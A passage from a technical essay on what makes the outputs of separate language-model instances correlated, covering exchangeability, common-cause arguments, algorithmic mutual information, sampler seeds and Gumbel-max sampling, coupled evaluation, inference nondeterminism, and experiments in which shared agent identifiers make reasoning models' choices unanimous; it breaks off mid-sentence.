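De Finetti's θ need not be a cause of anything. Suppose each instance reads a tally of all earlier answers and says yes with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of the n earlier answers were yes. (This is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.) The outputs have the same joint distribution as those of isolated instances that share a yes-probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But here each output influences all the later ones, and there is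 no fixed yes-probability. θ is only the share of yeses that the sequence eventually approaches. The theorem guarantees that the outputs are independent given some variable, but identifying that variable with something the weights determine requires knowing how the model runs.

### Reichenbach's principle and constants

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause C that screens off the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* adds that C must make both A and B more probable and have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

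Suppose there are two possible sets of weights. Each instance says yes with probability 0.9 under the lenient set and 0.1 under the other. Let A and B be the events that the first and second instances say yes, and let C be the event that both are running the lenient weights. If C has probability 1/2, all the conditions for a common cause hold. If the lenient weights are certain to be running, C has probability 1, which the principle doesn't allow, and A and B are uncorrelated, so there is no correlation to explain.

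Constant weights can't be a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, but they can be one in the sense of a causal graph, where the arrow W → Y_1 means that replacing the weights would change how the first output comes about. The weights therefore causally influence both outputs even if no one ever replaces them, but they contribute to a correlation only relative to probabilities that allow more than one set of weights. Those probabilities might describe a company that sends users to one of two models at random, or a person who is unsure which model she is using. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the weights actually vary only in the first.

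### Two programs that print the digits of pi

One instance's output can be evidence about another's even for someone who knows the weights and the prompt. Suppose an engineer has a model's complete weights and the prompt that two instances will receive. At temperature zero, these determine the answer, but she can't do billions of multiplications in her head, so she is unsure what the answer will be until an instance prints it. Once one instance has printed "yes", she is sure that the other will too, leaving hardware noise aside.

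*Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, states that all statistical correlations are ultimately due to causal influences. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected with two examples. In the first, two copies of the same program run on opposite sides of the universe and give the same outputs, with no causal influence between them. In the second, two planets orbiting different stars happen to have the same orbital period, so their positions stay in step. The reader granted that the laws of physics could count as the common cause but thought that this stretched the word too far.

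Jonathan Richens, one of the post's seven authors and a research scientist on Google DeepMind's alignment team, replied that deterministic programs have no correlation. If the first program is certain to output a and the second is certain to output b, the probability of both is 1, which equals 1 × 1, so the product rule holds. Two programs can give correlated random outputs only if they share some randomness, which is their common cause.

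The reader then gave a more specific example, in which both programs print the binary digits of pi. Someone who doesn't know a particular digit gives each program a 0.5 probability of printing 0. The probability that both print 0 is also 0.5, rather than 0.25, so the outputs are dependent. The reader described these probabilities as something in the observer's mind. Their common source is the observer's uncertainty about pi, which doesn't causally influence either program. Another participant replied that the digits are random only relative to logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows), not in the statistical sense. The reader accepted the post's claim on the understanding that "statistical" has this narrower meaning.

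Richens also objected that the successive digits of pi aren't independent samples from one distribution, and that treating them as independent samples can create the appearance of correlation. He proposed replacing pi with a string of coin flips stored in both programs. Someone must then have flipped the coins and copied the results, which is a common cause. The reader replied that the universe could contain two identical random strings that arose separately, though this becomes vanishingly unlikely as the strings get longer. The reader also argued that the digits of pi are independent in the observer's mind, because learning the 100th digit doesn't change her probabilities for the 101st.

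Specifying what varies resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose someone picks a position in pi at random and asks both programs for the binary digit there. As far as anyone has checked, zeros and ones are about equally common, so over many rounds both programs print 0 about half the time and both print 1 about half the time. These frequencies show an ordinary correlation, and the random position is its common cause, just as a shared prompt would be. Richens is right that correlations of this kind have a causal source.

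If the position is fixed instead, nothing varies. Repeating the experiment gives the same pair of digits every time, and the covariance is zero, again as Richens said. But the reader is right about a person who has to bet before anyone has computed that digit. After seeing the first program print 1, she should stake almost anything on the second printing 1 as well, whereas before she should have accepted only even odds. Reichenbach's principle, as a claim about frequencies, neither explains this nor conflicts with it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle doesn't seem to be universally valid even where it does apply, and that philosophers don't agree on the circumstances in which it holds.)

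The engineer with the downloaded model is in the same position as the bettor. Even at higher temperatures, she has the weights but doesn't know the probability of a yes, because she would have to run the network to find it. Until she does, she may reasonably start from 1/2 and move to 2/3 after one yes, as she would if she had never seen the file. When we say that fixing the weights makes outputs independent, we are assuming either that probabilities are frequencies or that they describe the beliefs of an observer who can work out everything the weights imply.

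### Measuring what two single objects have in common

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) aim to reason causally about single objects without using probabilities. For example, if two essays are sufficiently alike, a teacher can conclude that one author copied from the other, or both from a third, without needing a statistical sample of essays.

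Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. It is the number of bits we save by describing the strings together instead of separately. There is also a conditional version, I(x : y | z), which measures the saving for someone who already has z.

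The algorithmic Markov condition is the counterpart, for strings, of the rule that a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. It requires that a string have no algorithmic mutual information with its non-effects, given the shortest description of its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each string from its direct causes and its own extra input, and the extra inputs share no information. This is close to Y_i = f(W, X_i, U_i), with the random numbers U_i as the extra inputs. They also prove that d-separation works in this setting. It follows that if two strings have substantial algorithmic mutual information, one influenced the other or something influenced both.

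In one example, two people each write down the first 1,000 binary digits of pi. The match would suggest that they had communicated if we didn't recognize the digits, but two people could easily have had the same idea. A very short program prints these digits, so each string has low complexity, and the two strings can't share more information than either contains. By this measure, the matching outputs of two pi programs need no common cause, which agrees with the LessWrong reader, but they also show hardly any dependence, which the reader would not have accepted.

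Suppose two instances of a language model at temperature zero write the same 500-word answer. No very short program can print that text without other input, so the algorithmic mutual information between the two copies is perhaps a few thousand bits, and the match needs a common cause to explain it. Given the weights and the prompt, a short program can run the network and print the answer. The second copy then adds almost no information, so the conditional mutual information is close to zero. The weights and prompt therefore screen off the two answers from each other, even though neither the weights nor the prompt ever varied.

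The same approach covers separate random draws from fixed weights. Janzing and Schölkopf give an example in which a string selects one of two distributions for each position, and two samples are drawn independently from the selected distributions. Similarly, suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of answering yes to some of 1,000 yes-or-no prompts and a 0.1 probability for the rest, with no pattern to which prompts get which probability. Two groups of instances each answer every prompt 20 times, with separate random numbers for each answer.

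Since the weights are fixed, the statistical mutual information between the groups is zero. But a majority vote in the first group reveals which prompts have the high yes-probability. Describing the second group's answers takes about 1,000 bits to list those prompts and 9,400 bits for the chance variation. Someone who has the first group's answers can skip the list, so the algorithmic mutual information is about 1,000 bits. For an observer who initially thinks each prompt is equally likely to have either yes-probability, the statistical mutual information is also about 1,000 bits. In this example, the algorithmic measure treats the fixed weights as unknown, much as the observer does, but it doesn't require a choice of starting probabilities.

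Janzing and Schölkopf cite a theorem that limits how far the two measures can diverge. If P is a computable joint distribution of two strings, their expected algorithmic mutual information exceeds their statistical mutual information by at most 2K(P), up to a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. K(P) is small for the pi programs, so the algorithmic measure can exceed the statistical one only slightly, but K(P) could be enormous for a large language model.

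Janzing and Schölkopf also assume that the mechanisms producing the strings are independent of each other. When two objects come from the same complicated rule, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link to explain the match, such as one engineer having designed both machines. Someone who drew two instances as separate boxes and left out W would therefore have to add something like W, because two networks would not have the same billions of weights by coincidence.

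Whether a match is surprising also depends on background information. Any two human genomes have a lot in common because both are human, but similarity beyond what is typical suggests that the two people are related. Likewise, if the outputs of two instances are more similar than their weights explain, that would suggest a shared prompt or seed.

The measure has serious practical drawbacks. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, though Janzing and Schölkopf discuss computable substitutes. They leave open how much mutual information is enough to infer a link between two particular strings. A single yes or no is too short to be evidence of a link, because the unspecified constant is larger than the answer. Janzing and Schölkopf also point out that a text and its encrypted version can be closely related, yet no efficient test could detect the relation without the key if the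 encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe.

The measure also ignores running time. If a short program takes a billion years to print a digit of pi, that digit still counts as having almost no information. Similarly, a model's answer counts as known given the weights and the prompt, even if no one has run the model yet. The algorithmic Markov condition therefore describes how two outputs are related, but not the uncertainty of an engineer who hasn't computed them.

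### Probabilities for calculations nobody has finished

Ordinary probability theory also cannot describe someone who knows a model's weights and prompt but is unsure of its answer at temperature zero. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016), using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Whatever follows from a statement must be at least as probable as the statement, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, if she knows the model's weights and prompt, she must already be certain of its answer at temperature zero.

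Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard for reasoners with limited time. They treat a reasoner's current probability for a statement as the price at which she will buy or sell shares in it. A share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. Roughly, the reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from her over time while risking only a limited amount. They call such a reasoner a logical inductor and give an algorithm that produces one.

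If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of a late digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns how statements are related before it can check whether they are true. For example, if a program can't output both 0 and 1, the inductor learns to give the two outputs probabilities that add up to at most about 1, before it has the resources to run the program.

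Suppose two programs use different formulas for the binary digits of pi, and mathematicians can prove that they always agree. For late digits, a logical inductor would come to give a probability of about 0.5 to each program printing 0, and almost no probability to a disagreement. The probability that both print 0 would then also be about 0.5. These are the LessWrong reader's figures, and they now follow from a standard of good reasoning. If the two programs are exact copies with the same input, the inductor doesn't need to learn that they agree, because a claim about the output of one is the same mathematical claim as for the other.

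The theory is less useful for predicting how two particular instances will respond to one particular prompt. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly the probabilities become good are poor. A logical inductor remains one even if its probabilities are changed on a few days, so the standard doesn't determine what anyone should believe about a given answer today. The algorithm is also too inefficient for practical use, and it includes no way to choose which questions deserve more thought. An engineer who wants to know what a model will answer would do better to run the model. The theory is more relevant to an instance that must choose before it can find out what its copies will do, and whose choice may be evidence about theirs.

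Logical induction can give a high probability to two programs agreeing, but it doesn't supply a causal graph. It has no arrows to identify one calculation as the common source of both outputs, and no counterpart of d-separation for working out which intermediate results would make the outputs independent. The LessWrong participant who brought up logical uncertainty thought there might be a logical common "cause" behind such correlations but didn't think anyone yet knew how to formalise it.

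The essay *Radical Probabilism* lists a related idea as unfinished work: a version of mutual information that takes thinking time into account. Two quantities might seem strongly correlated at first and less so as we work out each in more detail. For instance, the engineer might expect her model to give the same answer to two similar prompts, then trace the calculations and find that the answers depend on different parts of the network. Her expectation would have changed because she had done more of the calculation, while the weights and prompts stayed the same.

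## What do the sampler's random numbers contribute?

The weights and the prompt determine the probability of every possible next token, and the sampler uses random numbers to pick one. How closely these numbers link the outputs of two instances depends on whether the instances share them and on how the sampler uses them.

### From scores to a token

The network's last step gives each token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

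p_t = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_s / T), summing over all tokens s

Suppose only three tokens are possible, A, B and C, with scores 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the temperature is 1 unless the user changes it. Users can also restrict the choice to the most probable tokens, which, like computing the probabilities, involves no chance.

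Temperature affects how strongly a shared prompt links two outputs. In the two-prompt example, where a model says yes with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the correlation between two instances with separate random numbers was 0.64. At temperature 0.5, those probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the correlation rises to 0.95. At temperature 2, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25. Each instance's own random numbers add variation that the other doesn't share, and a higher temperature increases that variation.

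The sampler can use its random numbers in two main ways. In the cumulative method, it lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws one uniform number U. At the temperature 1 probabilities, the output is A if U is below 0.6, B if U is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C otherwise.

The Gumbel-max method draws a separate random number for every token. It adds the number G_t to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

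token = argmax over t of (log p_t + G_t)

Each G_t comes from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can sample by calculating −ln(−ln V) from a uniform random number V between 0 and 1. To see why this gives the right probabilities, let E_t = −ln V_t, which has an exponential distribution. Then ln p_t + G_t = ln(p_t / E_t), so the winner is the token with the smallest E_t / p_t. We can treat E_t / p_t as token t's finishing time in a race, which averages 1/p_t, and a token with probability 0.6 finishes first 60% of the time.

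Programs often skip the logarithms. The code in vLLM's *topk topp sampler* divides each probability by an exponential random number and takes the token with the largest ratio. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in the machine-learning library PyTorch is also a form of Gumbel-max.

### How a seed fixes the draws

A computer usually makes its random numbers with a fixed formula. A toy version stores a whole number x between 0 and 15. For each output, it replaces x with the remainder of 5x + 3 after division by 16, then returns the new x divided by 16. If the starting x, called the seed, is 7, it always produces 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and so on. Real generators have far more possible states and their outputs pass for random in most tests, but they are just as repeatable. According to PyTorch's documentation, setting the seed to the same value before each call can make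 an operation that uses random numbers give identical results.

The seed therefore fixes the draw for every token in the text. Numerical error aside, a hundred runs with the same weights, prompt and seed all give the same answer.

### Two instances with the same draw

Suppose two instances receive slightly different prompts and output "yes" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Each outputs "yes" if its uniform draw between 0 and 1 is below its own probability. If both use the same draw, both output "yes" whenever the draw is below 0.6.

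| | Separate draws | Same draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Only the first says yes | 0.18 | 0 |
| Only the second says yes | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Both say no | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In both columns, the first instance says yes 60% of the time and the second 70%, so someone who studied either instance alone couldn't tell which column applied. But the shared draw adds 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 to the covariance, and dividing by the two standard deviations (0.49 and 0.46) gives a correlation of about 0.80.

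For yes-probabilities p and q, with p the smaller, the correlation under a shared draw simplifies to

ρ = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

If two instances answer yes with probabilities p and q and use the same random draw, the correlation between their answers is 1 when p = q and falls as the probabilities move apart. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the correlation is only 0.01, because almost any draw gives a no from the first instance and a yes from the second.

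Gumbel-max gives the same table when there are two possible answers. The output is yes if the log-probability of yes plus its noise exceeds the log-probability of no plus its noise. Only the difference between the two noise values matters, and that difference acts as a single shared draw.

With three or more answers, the cumulative method and Gumbel-max differ. Suppose one instance gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. With separate draws, they pick the same letter 31% of the time. With shared draws, they match 60% of the time under the cumulative method and about 68% under Gumbel-max. If the cumulative method draws U = 0.65, the first instance picks B and the second picks C, because B covers a different stretch of the line for each instance. This happens even though B is more probable for the second instance than for the first, by a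 larger proportion than C is. Gumbel-max ties the noise to the token, so here the second instance picks B whenever the first does. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this kind of consistency counterfactual stability.

In longer texts, the dependence created by a shared seed can weaken after the two outputs first differ. From then on, the instances compute their next probabilities from different texts. The seed still supplies the same noise for the tenth token of each, but that token may be the verdict in one text and a comma in the other.

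### Why evaluators share random numbers on purpose

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on a test without knowing that they are identical copies. If each copy samples with its own random numbers, one will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and the evaluator may need many answers to be confident that neither is better. If the copies share random numbers, their answers always match. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use this sharing of random numbers, which they call coupled generation, to compare models that differ.

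The saving comes from the covariance between the two models' scores. For a given question, the variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If yes is the correct answer in the example above, this variance is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 with separate draws and 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 with a shared draw. The average difference is 0.1 either way, but estimating it with a standard error of 0.03 takes 500 pairs of answers with separate draws and 100 with shared draws.

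The reduction in samples was smaller in their experiments. For two Llama models, with roughly 1 and 3 billion weights, coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error on college computer science questions. For more similar models, it needed up to 75% fewer. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated even with shared noise, so coupling didn't help.

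Coupling can change the result when evaluators count how often one model's answer beats another's. With separate draws, the model with yes-probability 0.6 beats the other 18% of the time and loses 28% of the time. With a shared draw, it never wins and loses 10% of the time. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, but with three or more models and several questions, the order of their average win rates can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which three models have these probabilities of producing the preferred answer:

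| | First question | Second question | Average win rate, separate draws | Average win rate, shared draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first when the models use separate random draws, but Model 1 ranks first when they share them. A smaller change in ranking appeared in a test on 500 user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with separate draws, while the original alone ranked first with shared draws.

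Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that the usual rankings may partly reflect the randomness of generation. Win rates from separate draws are still valid estimates of how often a person who receives one fresh answer from each model would prefer the first model's answer, which may be exactly what an evaluator wants to know. Evaluators who compare average scores don't have to choose between two quantities, because coupling leaves the averages unchanged and often reduces the error.

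### Shared seeds across different questions

A shared seed can also link answers to unrelated questions. Izhar Ali tested this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* by having a model answer the same set of questions in many separate passes. The weights don't change between passes, so a gap in the model's knowledge lowers the chance of a correct answer equally on every pass. It can't make the model get two questions right on the same passes and wrong on the others. That pattern has to come from something the questions in a pass share, such as a seed.

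Ali recorded the results in a correctness matrix with a row for each pass and a column for each question, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong carry little information, so Ali kept only those it answered correctly in between 5% and 95% of passes, then computed the correlation between each pair of remaining columns.

With 100 passes, each of these correlations has a sampling error of about 0.1, so examining them one by one wouldn't reveal much. The test instead pools them using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The largest eigenvalue measures how much the most variable weighted combination of questions varies from pass to pass, when each question is scaled to have variance 1. If the questions were independent and the number of passes unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1. If n questions all had correlation κ with one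 another, the largest would be 1 + (n − 1)κ. For 101 questions, a correlation of only 0.05 would raise it to 6.

A finite number of passes spreads the eigenvalues even when the questions are independent. For large matrices, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the upper edge of this spread as (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. For 173 questions and 100 passes, the edge is 5.36. Ali counted the eigenvalues above the edge and compared the largest one with those of 1,000 simulated matrices that had the same pass rates but independent answers.

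In twelve runs, every answer had its own seed. These runs covered five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, three sets of questions (general-knowledge exams, choosing the right continuation of a passage, and school mathematics) and temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. None of the twelve had an eigenvalue above the edge, and the largest eigenvalue in each was within the normal range of the simulations. In another run, all questions in a pass shared a seed. In two others, all questions in a pass shared five example questions with answers, which Ali redrew for each pass and put at the start of every prompt.

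| Shared by the questions in a pass | Model | Largest eigenvalue | Edge | Eigenvalues above the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.56 | 2.74 | 0 |
| Nothing | Llama-3-8B | 4.97 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Seed | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.00 | 2.69 | 4 |
| Example questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.77 | 3.86 | 2 |
| Example questions | Llama-3-8B | 11.31 | 6.89 | 2 |

The shared seed acted mainly through the answer letters. All the questions were multiple choice, and the sampler draws one random number for each token. If the draw for "B" is favourable when the model is about to give its letter, it is favourable for every question in that pass. The model then tends to get the questions whose correct answer is B right and the others wrong. Each letter's share of the answers varied from pass to pass about 12 times as much as it did after Ali shuffled each question's answers across passes.

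These gains and losses cancelled out in the total score, so the number of correct answers per pass varied no more than it would with independent answers. An evaluator who looked only at total scores would have missed the shared seed.

The example questions affected the two models differently. Llama-3-8B tended to copy their answer letters, so a pass whose examples had many C answers produced more C answers. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but two passes that shared an example still agreed more on the borderline questions than passes that shared none. Ali didn't identify what in the examples caused this.

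The twelve negative results rule out some kinds of dependence better than others. In simulations, the test always detected a weak influence that gave all 173 of Llama-3-8B's borderline questions a correlation of about 0.025 with one another. It detected the same influence only 47% of the time among Qwen2.5-7B's 43 borderline questions. When only nine questions were linked, with correlations of about 0.1, it detected the link at most a quarter of the time. The test could therefore miss dependence within a small group of related questions, although the causal graph gives no reason to expect such dependence when every answer has its own seed. The positive result for seeds is clear but comes from a single run of one model.

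Answer letters also mattered when Ali compared 24 different models at temperature zero, where random draws play no part. Each model answered 500 questions four times, with the options moved to new letters each time. The main pattern in the results was that stronger models got more questions right. The second pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. Much of this second pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was A.

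A marginal excess of shared errors remained when a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. The excess disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of close relatives, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each pair may fail together because of common training data, but the study didn't test this.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs

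Two runs with the same weights and prompt often produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where random numbers play no part. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

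All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts split further after that, and two picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time, though many of the differences may be as minor as the first.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each score in a language model depends on many long sums. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a different order of addition can change which one has the higher score, and everything the model writes afterwards is then based on a different text.

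Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of additions changes mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another program for running models. A common alternative explanation is that the order depends on which of a graphics chip's many processors finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

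When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without these routines and 42 seconds with an improved version of them.

Rounding is less likely to change a short answer. Ali collected all 48,000 answers from the 24 models twice at temperature zero, using vLLM's settings for repeatable output, and only 6 of the chosen options changed.

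### Do requests served together become correlated?

Two requests in one batch have the same batch size, so the batch is a common cause of their rounding errors. In the causal graph, this adds a path between the outputs that stays open when the weights and both prompts are fixed. If two instances receive the same prompt at the same moment, we might expect their outputs to match more often than if they were served at different times. If the prompts differ, there is no obvious reason why a batch size that tips one answer towards yes should do the same to the other. Thinking Machines Lab didn't report whether texts from the same batch matched more often than others, and LMSYS describes only the mechanism. Whether the path produces a noticeable correlation is therefore untested.

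At temperatures above zero, the sampler itself could create a stronger link between outputs. It normally draws separate noise for each request in a batch, but vLLM's code for one type of AMD chip, the gfx1250, can apply a single set of noise values to the whole batch. This happens only if no request in the batch has its own seed or restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. According to a comment in the code, this is the common case, and the random numbers then take little compute to generate.

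If the code works as written, two requests with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7 of answering yes at the same step would have answers with a correlation of 0.80, as in the example above, even if the requests came from unrelated users. Several requests with the same prompt that started at the same step and advanced together would return the same text. Both effects are inferred from the code, and vLLM's documentation includes no measurement of them.

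### Default seeds

Most users never set a seed, so whether their runs share one depends on the default. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives the program's overall seed as 0 by default. Users can't leave it unset, because parts of the program that run in parallel sometimes have to sample the same tokens. Individual requests have no seed unless the user supplies one. Requests without one normally draw different random numbers from the program's shared generator.

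When vLLM's overall seed is 0, separate runs of a program can produce the same results, even at temperatures above zero. A researcher who runs the same script ten times to collect ten samples may therefore get ten copies of one sample, perhaps with slight differences because vLLM doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default. The researcher can avoid this by sending the prompt ten times within one run or by giving each request a different seed.

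SGLang's deterministic mode uses a default sampling seed of 42, according to its guide, so anyone who wants several different answers to one prompt in that mode should set a different seed for each. By contrast, llama.cpp sets its default seed from the clock, so its output can change on every run, according to *Seed*, a guide to the program from the software company Aspose.

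## How do shared and similar prompts correlate what instances choose?

Giving each instance its own seed removes the correlation caused by shared random numbers, but the instances may still read some of the same text. If a detail of the prompt changes the probability of a choice, instances that see it tend to choose alike, even if the detail is irrelevant to the task.

Often two prompts have only a part in common. Call that part S, and suppose the rest of each prompt varies independently from one instance to the next. The weights are fixed and each instance has its own random numbers. Let m(S) be the probability that an instance says yes given S, averaged over everything else in its prompt. As with a fully shared prompt, the covariance is then the variance of this probability:

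Cov(Y_1, Y_2) = Var(m(S))

In the formula, the correlation depends on how much m varies between versions of the shared text, not on the text's length. A single shared digit can therefore create an almost perfect correlation, and ten shared pages create none if m is the same for every version of them. The shared example questions in Ali's experiment were an S that changed m, because they pulled answers towards certain letters.

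### From an identifier to a decision

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, studied a task in which a group does badly if its members all choose alike. According to the prompt, each instance belongs to a group whose members can't communicate, and each member either participates or stays out. The group's goal is to minimise the expected value of (f − q)², where f is the fraction that participates and q is the target, set to 1/3 in the main experiment. The prompt also contains an irrelevant subject line and usually an "agent_id", a number with 32 hexadecimal digits. It contains no instruction to choose at random.

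Several reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, acted as if they read the identifier as a fraction between 0 and 1 and participated when it was below the target. With a target of about 1/3, an instance whose identifier begins with 38 (about 0.22) participates, and one whose identifier begins with b4 (about 0.70) stays out. A model could instead give "participate" a probability of about 1/3 and leave the choice to the sampler.

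Ezaki and colleagues tested this threshold rule on 64 identifiers, using six models in ten settings and targets from 1/5 to 1/2. They measured the rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule says to participate minus the rate when it says not to, so 1 means that a model always follows the rule and 0 that it ignores it. Averaged over the targets, the effect was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and between 0.62 and 0.70 for Google's Gemini Flash models. GPT-5.4 mini instead leaned towards participating when the identifier was divisible by 1/q, and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules. With reasoning switched off, the three models tested followed neither rule. (These rules describe behaviour. The experiments don't reveal what the networks compute internally.)

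When a threshold model received exactly the same prompt twice at a target of 1/3, its two answers matched in 78% to 92% of cases, compared with about 50% for independent draws. Under the rule, the randomness comes mostly from the identifier rather than the sampler. The model participates about a third of the time across many random identifiers, but its answer for any single identifier is nearly fixed.

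### Groups of four

Ezaki and colleagues tested this effect on groups of four separate requests to one model, sent at different times, with 64 groups per condition. The four requests in a group always had the same subject line. In one condition each request had its own random identifier, in another all four shared one random identifier, and in a third they had different identifiers from the same millisecond. The third condition used UUIDv7s, a common type of identifier that begins with its creation time, so the four identifiers had the same leading digits.

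| Model | Identifiers | Participation | Average loss | Unanimous groups | Unanimous if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | Private | 36% | 0.041 | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Shared | 36% | 0.211 | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Same millisecond | 95% | 0.385 | 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Private | 30% | 0.047 | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shared | 32% | 0.192 | 88% | 22% |
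| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same millisecond | 93% | 0.368 | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Private | 36% | 0.051 | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Shared | 36% | 0.092 | 33% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Same millisecond | 42% | 0.060 | 11% | 14% |

The last column is p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, the probability that four independent instances with participation rate p all choose alike.

Sol participated 36% of the time whether its identifiers were private or shared, so someone testing one instance at a time would have seen no difference. But with a shared identifier, 91% of Sol's groups were unanimous. Since Sol's answer depends almost entirely on the identifier, m(S) is close to 0 for some identifiers and close to 1 for others, and its variance is almost as large as possible. Luna's answers depended less on the identifier (repeated answers matched in only 63% of cases), and sharing an identifier affected its groups much less.

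Identical prompts alone don't explain the unanimity. When Ezaki and colleagues left out the identifier, the four members of a group still received the same prompt, but only 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices. This control also makes it unlikely that the unanimity came from a hidden link between the requests, such as a common seed at OpenAI.

In the same-millisecond condition, the leading digits put every identifier at about 1/157 of the range, well below the target of 1/3, so nearly every instance of Sol and Gemini participated. Luna followed the threshold rule less closely and participated only 42% of the time. Sol's and Gemini's groups were also mostly unanimous, but no more often than independent instances with the same high participation rate would be. The instances agreed without being dependent, and counting unanimous groups wouldn't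 distinguish this from the effect of a shared identifier.

### Separating a shared bias from a correlation

The group's loss can make the distinction. Suppose n exchangeable choices each have mean μ and variance v, and every pair has covariance c. The fraction that participates is f = (Y_1 + … + Y_n)/n, which also has mean μ. The variance of the total is nv + n(n − 1)c, and dividing by n² gives the variance of f. An expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so

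E[(f − q)²] = (μ − q)² + [v + (n − 1)c] / n

The first term is the bias the instances share. The term v/n is the chance variation that would remain if they chose independently, and (n − 1)c/n is the variation that the correlation adds.

For four independent instances that each participate with probability 1/3, the bias is zero, c is zero and v is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The loss is (2/9)/4 = 1/18, or about 0.056, which Ezaki and colleagues use as their reference value. If the four always choose alike, c equals v and the loss is 2/9, or about 0.222, which is close to Sol's loss of 0.211 under a shared identifier.

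In an analysis added after the data were in, Ezaki and colleagues split the observed losses in this way, using a slightly more general formula that lets the four members have different participation rates:

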